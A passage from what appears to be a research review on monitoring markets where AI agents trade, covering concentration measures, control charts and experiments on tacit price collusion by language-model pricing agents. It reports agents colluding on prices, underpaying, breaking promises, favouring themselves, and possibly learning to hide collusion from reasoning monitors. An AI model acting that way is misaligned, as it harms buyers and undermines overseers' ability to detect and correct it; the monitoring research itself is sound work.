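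The length of the period measured affects the result too. For transfers of LINK, another crypto-token, Liu, Ji and Lin found an average HHI of 421 when they calculated it week by week, but 230 for the whole 90 days. Short periods can also exaggerate changes. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, some models' shares fell almost to zero within windows of ten steps and then recovered. An observer should publish weekly and quarterly figures and use the same rules in every report.

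When some owners are unknown, the HHI should be given as a range. Suppose one known owner has 30 percent of sales, four others have 5 percent each, and 50 accounts with unidentified owners have 1 percent each. If the unidentified accounts all have different owners, the HHI is 900 + 100 + 50 = 1,050. If they all belong to the largest owner, that owner has 80 percent and the HHI is 6,400 + 100 = 6,500. In this market, identifying the owners would be much more useful than collecting more payment records.

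The gap is likely to be wide in practice. Liu, Ji and Lin grouped addresses using public labels that covered only about a third of the value transferred each week. The grouping still raised the average weekly HHI from 421 to 654 for LINK and from 386 to 667 for UNI. About half of each higher figure came from addresses belonging to the crypto exchange Binance, but Binance mostly moves its customers' assets. Anyone monitoring agent markets would need to take similar care with platforms that hold customers' wallets.

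### When is a large share a problem?

A large share gives a seller lasting power only if customers can't easily leave and rivals can't easily enter. Measuring this requires at least three more figures:

new sellers' share = sales by owners that first sold within the past 90 days ÷ all sales

survival = new sellers still selling after 90 days ÷ all new sellers in the group

margin = (price − inference cost) ÷ price

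Suppose two markets each have a leader with 80 percent of sales, so the HHI is at least 6,400 in both.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's price | 1.25 cents | 3 cents |
| Leader's inference cost | 1.15 cents | 1.15 cents |
| Leader's margin | 8% | 62% |
| New sellers' share of sales | 15% | 1% |
| Leader's share after it raises its price by 10% | 40% | 78% |

The leader in market A probably won by charging low prices, and it would lose half its business if it charged much more. Economists call such a market *contestable*. The leader in market B charges more than twice its inference cost and loses almost no buyers when it raises the price, perhaps because they depend on its long record or can't move their data. Market B's leader has entrenched power, although the two markets have nearly the same HHI.

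Newcomers can succeed in a concentrated market, as the market for AI models shows. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that this market's HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. The study calls the market "moderately concentrated", but it uses thresholds that the American authorities replaced in 2023. Under the current thresholds, a market with an HHI of 2,090 is still highly concentrated.

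Counting accounts can overstate entry because one owner can open ten in an afternoon, so an observer should count owners instead. Listings are also unreliable. Ling and colleagues contacted all 910 web hosts that Coinbase's catalogue listed for Base, and only 474 responded with a request for payment. A low rate of entry may have an innocent cause, since few sellers will join a market with little demand.

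High survival isn't always a sign of a healthy market either. Among x402 payers that stayed active for more than a week, Ling and colleagues found that 59 percent of the customers of advertised services lasted more than four weeks, compared with 94 percent of wallets making provably fictitious payments. Wash trades would distort survival rates for sellers too, so an observer has to remove them before calculating survival.

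*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* proposes a measure of customer loyalty that could help. The measure is the share of a buyer's next *m* purchases, after its first from a seller, that go to the same seller. If a buyer returns for seven of its next ten purchases, retention is 70 percent. High retention could mean that buyers are locked in or simply satisfied, and their response to a price rise would help to distinguish the two.

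Margins need the most careful interpretation. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes an auction in which model providers bid to serve users' requests. The cheapest provider that meets a quality standard wins most of the requests, and its margin settles at the difference between its average cost and that of the next-cheapest qualified provider. A high margin can therefore come from a large cost advantage in an open auction. Margins ranged from 10 to 71 percent depending on the task and the standard, so comparisons between sellers make sense only for similar work.

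The margin over inference cost also has to cover development, failed jobs and human reviewers, so a new seller may need a high margin just to break even. A low margin doesn't prove that the market is competitive, because an owner may be selling at a loss until its rivals give up. Tracking margins over time would help detect this, since they should rise after the rivals leave. A company that sells both models and agents can also charge its own agent a high price for inference, which moves the profit from the agent to the model. Detecting that requires data on the supplier's costs as well as the agent's.

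### Who trades with whom?

Market shares don't show whether every buyer can choose among the sellers. Suppose five equal sellers each serve a separate group of buyers. The HHI is 2,000, but every buyer depends on one seller. An observer has to examine the network of trades to find such patterns.

The simplest measure is the share of trades between pairs that have traded before:

repeat share = trades between existing pairs ÷ all trades

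A high share of repeat trades may indicate trust, habit or lock-in, but the share also rises automatically as a market ages, because more pairs have traded before. An observer can correct for this by randomly shuffling trading partners, keeping each agent's number of purchases and sales the same, and comparing the real repeat share with the shuffled one. In Diagon, Liu and colleagues tracked two related measures, the number of active pairs and how concentrated contracts were among them.

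Calculating these figures requires adding up all the payments between each pair of addresses, which some standard software doesn't do. Liu, Ji and Lin found that their software had kept only the latest payment from one address to another, which discarded about 85 percent of the value in the busiest part of each network. After correcting the mistake, they had to withdraw one of their findings.

*Reciprocity* is the share of trading links that run both ways. If agent A buys from B and B also buys from A, both links are reciprocal. In a dense network many links will have a return link by chance, so the corrected version is

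reciprocity = (*r* − *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

where *r* is the share of links with a return link and *d* is the share of all possible links that exist. For example, 25 agents have 600 possible links. If 48 exist, *d* is 0.08, and if half of those have a return link, the corrected figure is (0.5 − 0.08) ÷ 0.92, or about 0.46. On x402, Ling and colleagues found 0.025.

A rise in reciprocity would be one of the clearest signs that agents had begun to trade with one another rather than just buy from companies. It could be harmless, if agents with complementary skills are buying from each other. It could also come from wash trades, which an observer would have to remove from the data first.

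To detect trading blocs based on AI models, an observer can compare trade within model families with what their sizes would predict:

excess family trade = observed share within families − Σ (family's share of purchases × family's share of sales)

If five families each make a fifth of all purchases and a fifth of all sales, the expected share of trade within families is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 20 percent. If 60 percent of trade stays within families, the excess is 40 percentage points. Liu and colleagues measured the share of trade between families without this correction, which worked in Diagon because all the families started with the same number of agents. In a live market, one family might be better at coding and attract business from coders in its own family as well as from everyone else. The comparison should therefore cover one type of work at a time.

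Measuring dependence on single suppliers requires an HHI for each buyer, calculated from each supplier's share of the buyer's purchases. A buyer with one supplier scores 10,000, and a buyer that splits its spending equally between two scores 5,000. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) applies this measure to Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The paper excludes buyers that score 5,000 or more because they may be making wash trades. This rule removed 0.4 percent of purchases but 3.9 percent of the money.

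The same score can thus indicate wash trading or dependence, or mean very little. A buyer that has made only one purchase always scores 10,000, so an observer should set a minimum number of purchases. Dependence appears to be common in x402 payment data. On Solana, 95 percent of payers sent at least 90 percent of their payments to one recipient, according to Ling and colleagues, though much of that activity came from wallets with a shared source of funds.

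A supplier's importance also depends on how much its customers sell. If ten research agents with 70 percent of the market all buy timber price data from one service, its failure could interrupt 70 percent of sales, even if the service earns very little. An observer can estimate the sales at risk by adding up the sales of every agent that buys nearly all of an essential input from the same supplier. This estimate will be too high if the agents could switch suppliers within minutes, so the observer should also report the number of alternative suppliers.

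### How evenly do agents share wealth and work?

The Gini coefficient of wealth shows whether earlier success is turning into a lasting advantage. An agent's wealth is its balance plus what others owe it, minus its own debts. The total should also include inference credit, since an agent may hold more of it than of money.

Measures of inequality must include agents that have failed, or inequality will seem to fall whenever a poor agent disappears. In a live market, bankrupt agents are hard to distinguish from agents whose owners retired them, so it would help to record why each agent stopped.

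Balances can also mislead because they depend on when principals withdraw their agents' earnings, which may be every night or only after a year. Profits over a fixed period are easier to compare. *BLAST* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents trade rights to use radio frequencies, measures the Gini coefficient of profits along with the HHI of the rights that agents hold.

The Gini coefficient is a poor substitute for the HHI. When Liu, Ji and Lin changed the rules for counting UNI holders, the HHI changed 21-fold but the Gini coefficient changed by less than 0.003. Outsiders can also distort the Gini coefficient with tiny payments. In one week, scammers sent at least 380,000 such payments of LINK to advertise fake giveaways. The Gini coefficient of amounts received rose to 0.999, while the HHI hardly changed.

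Observers should calculate a separate Gini coefficient for access to work, using the number or value of jobs each agent gets. An agent that can't get work can't build a track record, and the effect on its wealth may show up only later. Access may be unequal because some agents lack the skill or didn't bid, so observers should compare agents that were qualified and bid for the same job. This requires a record of losing bids.

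Even then, the Gini coefficient doesn't show who assigns the work. In the energy worlds, giving the elected agent control of the puzzles barely changed the coefficient for assignments, but it raised that agent's own share by about 29 percentage points. If agents take turns in charge and each favours itself, their totals can end up fairly equal. Marketplace observers should therefore also measure how much work the operator gives its own agents.

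Zhang and Shang also recorded the longest period any agent went without a puzzle. That period grew by nearly four days when running out of energy no longer mattered. The agents in those worlds kept only nine of their 36 promises of access, so an observer should measure access from actual assignments rather than from what agents tell one another.

### The measures and the data they need

Some entries in the last column refer to a close relative of the measure rather than the exact formula.

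| Measure | Data needed besides payments | What a change could mean | Innocent explanation | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-fixed share of sales | Quotes, units, compute index | Rise: compute is becoming a unit of account | Sellers kept a toolkit's default | None with agents, adapted from trade economics |
| HHI by account | None | Rise: one seller is taking over | A small rival closed | Agent simulations |
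| HHI by owner | Owners | Rise: more power over prices | Better records of ownership | Crypto-token ledgers |
| HHI by model supplier | Sellers' models | Rise: dependence on one company | One supplier released a better model | Market for AI models |
| New sellers' share and survival | Owners, start and end dates | Fall: barriers to entry | Weak demand | Simulations of late entry, x402 payers |
| Margin over inference cost | Model tokens used and their price | Rise: power over prices | Lower costs or money spent on development | An auction for inference |
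| Repeat share | None | Rise: trust or lock-in | The market is older | Diagon |
| Reciprocity | Owners | Rise: agents trade with one another | Complementary skills | Diagon, x402 |
| Excess family trade | Both parties' models | Rise: trading blocs | One family is better at the work | Diagon |
| HHI of each buyer's suppliers | Type of purchase | Rise: dependence | Few purchases | Polymarket, to detect wash trades |
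| Gini coefficient of wealth or profit | Balances, debts, costs | Rise: advantages are compounding | Principals withdraw money at different times | Energy worlds, Diagon, *BLAST* |
| Gini coefficient of jobs | Bids and qualifications | Rise: some agents can't get work | Some agents didn't bid | Energy worlds, Diagon |

An observer could calculate all of these from the following minimum set of fields:

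- **Quotes:** seller, type of work, amount, unit, any rule for adjusting the price, and the times when the quote started and ended
- **Jobs:** job number, buyer, seller, all bids, who chose the winner, agreed price, and times of agreement and delivery
- **Payments:** job number, paying and receiving accounts, amount, currency and time
- **Accounts:** owner, skills, first and last day of activity, reason for stopping, balance and debts
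- **Computing:** each party's model and supplier, the model tokens used for the job, and the price paid for them
- **Compute index:** a public price series for inference, with the time of every update

Payments need a job number that connects them to their quotes, because buyers don't always pay what they agreed. In Diagon, buyers underpaid for 14 percent of the work that met an adequate standard. An observer who saw only the payments would have mistaken these underpayments for lower prices.

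The observer should know which model each agent runs on, but the other agents don't necessarily need to. The Diagon experiment with revealed model families suggests that publishing this information to everyone could create the blocs that an observer wants to detect.

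## How can a real change be told from noise or a shared cause?

An observer can tell a real change from noise by comparing the change with how much the figure normally varies. Finding the cause is harder, because the observer has to compare sellers affected by a possible cause with unaffected sellers, or change one condition and see what happens to prices. Researchers have done both in simulated markets, but nobody seems to have validated a method on a live market of AI agents.

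### Baselines and alarm limits

A *control chart* compares each new value of a figure with its past values, using a baseline, a measure of normal variation and an alarm limit. Suppose a seller's share of daily sales averages 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the observer sets the limit at three standard deviations from the average, the chart raises an alarm when the share falls below 17 percent or rises above 23 percent.

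If the share follows a normal distribution, it will cross one of these limits by chance on 0.27 percent of days, or about once a year. But tracking a dozen indicators for each of 17 types of work across a market already makes 204 indicators. With 200 independent indicators, there would be 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms a day on average, or about one every two days. Widening the limits to four standard deviations cuts this to about one every eleven weeks, but the seller's share could then reach 24 percent without an alarm.

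Real data will probably produce more false alarms than this. A baseline of only 20 days gives a rough estimate of usual variation, which raises the expected number of false alarms at three standard deviations to nearly two a day. Many market figures also don't follow a normal distribution. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) lists "heavy tails" among the best-known regularities of financial markets, meaning that very large price movements are more common than one would expect. If agents' prices behave the same way, an observer should set the limits from past data rather than from the normal distribution.

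### Charting what agents do

A control chart needs numbers, but much of what agents produce is text. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, turn the behaviour of a whole group of agents into one line on a chart:

1. The monitoring software puts the same questions to every agent at each step. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar answers.
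2. It measures how much the answers differ between agents and over time. It then gives each agent a position at each step, so that agents with similar answers are close together. The space has few dimensions, and in the tests it had only one.
3. It compares the positions of the whole group at each step with those at every other step. This reduces each step to a single point, and the points together form a line that shows how the group changes.
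4. It calculates the baseline and limits from the most recent points, 200 in the tests. Each new point replaces the oldest, so the baseline adapts.

The main tests used five GPT-4o-mini agents that answered 50 questions from their own databases. The correct answers to ten questions kept changing, and agents could learn the new answers by asking one another. The chart raised repeated alarms with a baseline fixed early in the run, even though the agents were only learning. Its line stayed mostly within the limits with the adapting baseline.

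Helm and colleagues then made one agent give a planted wrong answer up to three quarters of the time. When the agent reached that rate within 10 steps, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the line mostly stayed within the limits, although the other agents' accuracy fell and didn't recover. In some larger simulations, with simple programs instead of language models, the planted answer spread to most of the agents without raising the alarm rate.

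This was a question-and-answer exercise, not a market. An outsider can't put 50 questions to every seller's agent, and the chart doesn't show which agent has changed. The positions also depended on data from later in the run, which a live monitor wouldn't have. The last step of the method is easier to use, because an observer can apply an adapting baseline directly to a seller's share or an average price.

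### Slow changes

An adapting baseline can miss a slow rise to dominance. Suppose the seller with 20 percent of sales gains 0.1 percentage points a day, and the baseline is the average of the previous 20 days. Each day the seller's share is only about 1 point above the baseline, while the alarm limit is at least 3 points above it. After 100 days the seller has gained 10 points, but the growth alone has never come close to triggering an alarm. A random jump on top of the growth might trigger one, but that alarm would look like any other false alarm.

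An adapting chart also stops signaling a sudden change after a while. If the seller's share jumps to 30 percent and stays there, the chart raises an alarm, but after 20 days its baseline contains only the new level. From then on, an alarm is no more likely than if the share had never jumped, as Helm and colleagues prove for a simplified case.

The observer therefore also needs a fixed reference. If the baseline stays at 20 percent, the growing seller passes the 23 percent limit on day 31, leaving random variation aside. A *cumulative-sum test* is faster because it adds up small deviations:

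total today = total yesterday + today's share − 20 − 0.5

The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Subtracting an extra half point stops small random deviations from accumulating. With an alarm limit set at a total of 5, the test triggers on day 15, when the seller has gained only 1.5 points.

The reference in this test has to stay fixed too, since a cumulative sum measured against recent data can also miss slow drift. But a fixed reference will raise alarms whenever the market changes for good reasons, such as a better product. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems. An observer can at least run one chart against a fixed reference and another against recent data, and reset the fixed reference only after someone has explained the change.

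### Four reasons for prices to rise together

Suppose ten research agents all raise their price from 10 to 12 cents per answer in the same week. A price chart would clearly show the increase but not its cause.

Inference may have become more expensive. If each agent spent 8 cents per answer on inference and the price of inference rose 25 percent, each answer cost 2 cents more to produce. The agents may also share a model that reacts to the same situation in the same way, or the provider may have updated the model so that it sets higher prices.

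The remaining possibility is *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement, typically because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Buyers pay the higher price, just as they would if the sellers had an agreement. But collusion law focuses on explicit agreements and leaves tacit collusion legal, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

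### What pricing experiments have found

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Each seller ran on the cheapest current model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs each, and measured the results with a collusion index:

index = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

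The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs with stable prices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
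| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers' prices had usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. An observer who looked only at the resulting low profits would think the sellers were competing fiercely.

The experiment also shows how sellers that share a model can appear to collude. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. In four of the all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00 until the end, and the sellers earned less than half the competitive profit.

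It isn't clear that fear of retaliation kept prices high, even in the profitable markets. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time. Some of what the index counts as collusion may therefore be inertia.

Lee ran the experiment in two batches a day apart. For markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the index was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. Lee can't rule out that a provider changed a model overnight. But Lee compared the batches for all 11 combinations, and with that many comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one difference this significant about one time in nine.

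Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed the sellers' instructions and information one at a time. Their agents ran on an open DeepSeek model, with ten runs per condition. Two agents told to value future profits set prices 22 percent above the competitive level, while two told to value only current profits priced at the competitive level. With one agent of each kind, prices were 10 percent above it. When both were told to value future profits but one couldn't see its rival's past prices, prices were 7 percent above it. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, with prices 21 percent above the competitive level.

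Prices in the same experiments fell as sellers were added, but much of the fall is what competition alone would produce, not a sign that collusion faded. Keppo and colleagues report prices 11 percent above the competitive level with four sellers and 3 percent above it with five, but they compare all their prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In Lee's markets, which used the same demand formula and settings, the competitive price for four sellers was 1.33. Against that price, the four-seller prices are 23 percent too high, about the same as with two sellers. The equivalent figure for five sellers is about 15 percent.

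The way a company sets up its agent can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents competing with each other could sustain high prices when they chose a new price every round and saw the full history of rivals' prices. When agents worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

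### Separating the causes

Each explanation predicts something different about which sellers change their prices and when.

| Possible cause | Comparison or intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute price | Compare sellers whose inference costs rose with sellers on fixed-price contracts | Only sellers with higher costs raise prices, by about the extra cost |
| Shared model | Ask the model for an opening price with no market history, or move some sellers to another model | The same price appears without any history, and sellers that switch models diverge |
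| Model update | Compare sellers on the new version with sellers still on the old one | Prices change only on the new version, from the date of the update |
| Tacit collusion | Hide rivals' prices from some sellers, or have one seller cut its price | Prices fall when sellers can't see rivals, or rivals punish the cut and later return to the high price |

Tests for tacit collusion can give false positives. Lee's GPT sellers mostly followed a rule of staying close to their rivals' prices, so hiding those prices could change their behaviour even if they weren't colluding. Competitive sellers also match price cuts, so a later return to the high price is better evidence of collusion than the initial response.

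More than one cause can also operate at once. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded them for differing, whereas people learned to differ. In its own market, the agents set very similar prices on the first day, but the market's rules determined whether the prices stayed similar. Similar prices at the start therefore suggest a shared model, but if they persist, there may be another cause, such as the market's rules.

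Researchers who control the agents can test a proposed cause directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into agents' written reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices rose significantly, which suggests that these worries help keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting a different cause in simpler learning algorithms, which may settle on high prices because they haven't tried enough alternatives. Forcing those algorithms to experiment pushes prices towards the competitive level.

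In a live market, an observer usually has to rely on differences that arise on their own. For example, Lee recounts that in the study of German petrol stations, margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A rise in the wholesale price of petrol would have affected both kinds of market, so it's an unlikely explanation.

Such comparisons depend on good cost data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that an audit based on too high a cost can classify inflated prices as competitive. For example, a price of 12 cents looks competitive to an auditor who doesn't know that a private discount has cut the seller's inference cost from 10 cents to 7.

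Prices that respond to market conditions aren't proof of competition either. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), simple learning algorithms kept colluding as demand rose and fell. They charged less when demand was high, because undercutting a rival would have been most profitable then. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that whether regulators can distinguish such strategies from ordinary reactions depends on what data they can see.

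*A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) offers a preliminary check that needs less data. The test compares how well two statistical models fit prices, using the fact that competing sellers adjust their markups differently in response to their own products than to rivals' products. It performed at least as well as existing methods on simulated data, but it was designed for ordinary price competition between firms, not for AI agents.

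### Measuring information across a group

Another way to study coordination is information theory, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) distinguishes *redundancy*, information that several agents each carry, from *synergy*, information available only from several agents together.

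Ten sellers that always charge the same price are an example of redundancy, because any one seller's price reveals the other nine. For an example of synergy, suppose two sellers each change their prices in a random half of all weeks, and a third raises its price only in weeks after exactly one of them has made a change. Neither seller's record alone helps predict when the third will raise its price, but the two records together predict it perfectly.

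A practical test for synergy is

score = what the group's state reveals about its next state − the sum of what each agent reveals about it

A positive score indicates synergy, but a negative score is harder to interpret because redundancy lowers the score. If the group reveals 1 bit and ten identical agents each reveal that same bit, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, which may hide synergy among other agents.

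In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl compared each group's synergy score with scores from shuffled versions of its data to see how large a score could arise by chance. Across all 600 groups, the combined evidence for synergy was very strong. But only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual 5 percent significance test, which is no more than chance would produce. The score could therefore help researchers compare many markets, but it would be a poor way to monitor a single one.

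Calculating every kind of redundancy and synergy becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers usually examine pairs or groups of three. The results depend on what they count as a part, which outcome they try to predict, and over what period. In a market, a part could be an account, an owner or a model.

These measures also don't separate the four causes. Ten sellers that hold the same high price produce mostly redundancy, whether they are colluding, share a model or face the same costs. Riedl and Rosas count only synergy as emergence, so their criterion could exclude a lasting high price that nobody planned. The criterion is probably more useful for finding agents that have taken on different, complementary roles.

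### What simulations and financial markets can add

Simulations let researchers test a detection method against a known answer. Researchers can raise the cost of inference in one run, update the model in another and instruct the agents to collude in a third, then count how often the method identifies the right cause. They can also run the market with no change to measure the false-alarm rate. The results may not last because models change quickly, and Lee expects the ranking of the four models to become outdated.

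A market can unfold in too many ways for researchers to check them all. Inverso and colleagues calculate that three agents taking four actions each can interleave them in about 34,000 ways, and four agents taking five actions each can do so in almost 12 billion. Simulations therefore cover only a sample and may miss rare patterns.

Some regularities hold across many financial markets and periods. For example, the price impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. If agent markets have similar regularities, a departure from one could be a useful warning. But researchers found these patterns in long trading histories, which agent markets don't yet have. Inverso and colleagues propose a research programme rather than a working detector.

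The main obstacle to validation is the lack of live data. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues wrote that companies had started using language models for pricing too recently to generate public data at scale. Validation also requires a market where somebody knows the true cause of a price change. A marketplace operator could start with the easier causes, recording when models are updated and inference prices change, then checking whether a method attributes price movements to the right events. A finding of tacit collusion would be harder to validate because there is no agreement to check it against.

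## Who could do the monitoring, and what could they do with a warning?

Marketplace operators are in the best position to monitor trade between AI agents, but only on their own platforms. When agents trade across the open web, nobody has both the records and the authority. Regulators could demand records from the companies that hold them, but no regulator is known to have required regular data on trade among agents.

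### Who holds which records

| Holder | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace operator | Quotes, bids, jobs and sales on its own platform | Sales elsewhere, sellers' costs, often their models |
| Payment company | Payer, payee, amount and time, often the account holder's legal name | What the money bought, losing offers |
| Model provider | Text that each account sends and receives, model tokens used | Use of rival models, payments, later effects of an agent's actions |
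| Cloud company | How much computing each account rents | Prices, trading partners, usually the content of the work |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Routine data, many records held abroad |

Model providers may have the most revealing records, because an agent's reasoning about a price can pass through their systems. But Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a company running one agent can't observe what happens after that agent passes a harmful instruction to another company's agent. If someone runs an agent on their own computer, there is no provider to monitor it.

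Payment records also leave out the principal's instructions. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, shops, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

### One purchase across several platforms

Gong describes chains in which one agent buys data from another, pays a third for analysis and stores the records with a fourth service. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant hires a research agent on marketplace M for 12 USDC. The research agent buys timber prices by card from a data agent on marketplace N. The data agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer and pays a translation agent by monthly bank transfer.

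The operator of M has the bids and the 12 USDC sale, but no record of the other two purchases. The operator of N knows that someone bought timber prices, but not which report used them. One payment is recorded on a blockchain, one by a card network and one in a bank's books. The research agent's model provider may have text about the first two deals, but the data agent has no outside model provider.

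Suppose M has ten research agents with 10 percent of sales each, and nine of them depend on this data agent. The operator of M calculates an HHI of 1,000 and sees no reason to worry. The operator of N can tell that the data agent has nine regular customers, but not that they make 90 percent of the sales on M. If the data agent failed, most of the research on M could stop. To discover this in advance, someone would have to match the buyers on N with the sellers on M.

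A public authority could order both operators to hand over their records. But it would first have to suspect a problem that neither operator had noticed, and the two sets of records might use different identifiers for the same agent.

### Three settings for monitoring

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute divide agent systems into three settings according to the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

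| Setting | Proposed monitoring | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation in charge | Logs of every handoff, a map of which agents pass work to which, tests of human reviewers | The organisation itself |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Shared identities and logs, checks for patterns across all participants | The marketplace operator or a joint body |
| Open environment with no common authority | Maps of influence among agents, figures combined from volunteers | Nobody at present |

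When one organisation is in charge, the main difficulty is that agents produce material faster than people can review it. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. An organisation can also wrongly assume that it controls every agent in the system. For example, a company no longer does once a customer sends an agent to its service desk.

When several organisations share a marketplace, each can sign the records of its own agents' actions, and the shared log can be built to show any later changes. The operator can then look for prices that move together, bids that reinforce one another, and linked swings in supply or demand. Reid and colleagues want the marketplace's rules to require this data sharing, because sellers profit from collusion and have little reason to report it.

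They also suggest reading agents' written reasoning for signs of collusion. This is less dependable than watching prices because agents may not write down the real reason for a price. Developers who train agents against such a monitor may also teach them to hide collusion from it, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge.

In an open environment, a company can still protect itself by treating unknown agents as untrusted and limiting how much its agents spend with them. But Reid and colleagues conclude that the infrastructure for monitoring the whole population doesn't exist. No platform sits between all the participants, so there is no natural place to collect the data and no operator to maintain the system. They list methods that might work, such as statistical detection from partial data, but describe these as early-stage.

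Their conclusion rests on a review of research and on conversations with companies, and it is consistent with the payment studies. Ling and colleagues measured concentration across x402 from public records, which shows that outsiders can study one open payment system after the fact. But a standing monitor would also need a register of owners, records of losing bids and the power to act on what it found, and Ling and colleagues had none of these.

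### Linking agents to their principals

To calculate concentration by owner, an observer must know which agents have the same principal. Chan and colleagues propose two tools that could help. *Identity binding* means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. An *agent ID* is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. If an agent creates ten helpers, their IDs can point back to it, so that an observer doesn't count all eleven as independent buyers. The login credentials that agents use today work for one service at a time, so an observer can't use them to link an agent's activity across services.

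Identity binding can keep names private. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release one only when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. For market statistics, the intermediary could give each principal a code. An observer could then see, for example, that six accounts belong to principal 4071 without learning who that is.

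The intermediary's records would attract thieves, and a leak could expose whistleblowers or help attackers pick out valuable agents. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one.

The technical standards for such identities are fairly mature, but according to Reid and colleagues, no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service whose certificates helped make secure web connections nearly universal. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult without a central register. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which doesn't suit agents that run for months. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegation, from the principal's first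 instruction onwards.

### What financial markets tried

When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, banks and regulators struggled to work out their total exposure to its many subsidiaries. Governments then backed the *legal entity identifier*, a 20-character code that links a company to a public record of its name, address and, in many cases, parent company. Since 2018, EU rules have in effect stopped investment firms from trading on behalf of companies that lack one.

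A code typically costs tens of dollars a year, but many companies let theirs lapse. An owner can also set up several companies. Private individuals can't get a code, which would leave out many people who run agents. Agents appear and disappear much faster than companies do, so registering each principal once and linking its agents to that code would be more practical than registering every agent separately.

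Regulators also required dealers to report derivatives trades to central databases. Firms and databases recorded the same things in different ways, which made the totals unreliable. Regulators later had to agree on common codes for trades and products. The same problem could easily arise in agent markets. Reid and colleagues warn that two agents can use the same form and still disagree about what "deadline" means. One marketplace's "price" might include the cost of inference while another's excludes it.

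The most ambitious precedent is the American *consolidated audit trail*. After the flash crash of 2010, investigators took almost five months to publish their full explanation, partly because they had to piece together records from many trading venues. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the exchanges to build a single database that tracks every order for shares and options until it is filled or cancelled. The database therefore includes orders that never led to a trade, the equivalent of the losing bids that payment logs omit.

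Brokers only began reporting to the database in 2020, and it has cost well over $100 million a year to run. Critics objected to the cost and to storing so much personal data in one place, and in 2025 the commission dropped the requirement to report most individual investors' names, addresses and birth years. Copying this system for agents would make no sense at today's scale, because it would cost far more than agents spend through x402.

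### Cheaper ways to share data

Card networks may soon offer one of the simplest tools, a marker that flags an agent's involvement in a payment. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, may develop it, according to PYMNTS. Chan and colleagues suggest *agent channels*, separate entrances for agents to online services, which would make agents' transactions easier to count. Neither tool would fully separate agents from scripts. For example, a script could use the agents' entrance, or an agent could use the ordinary website.

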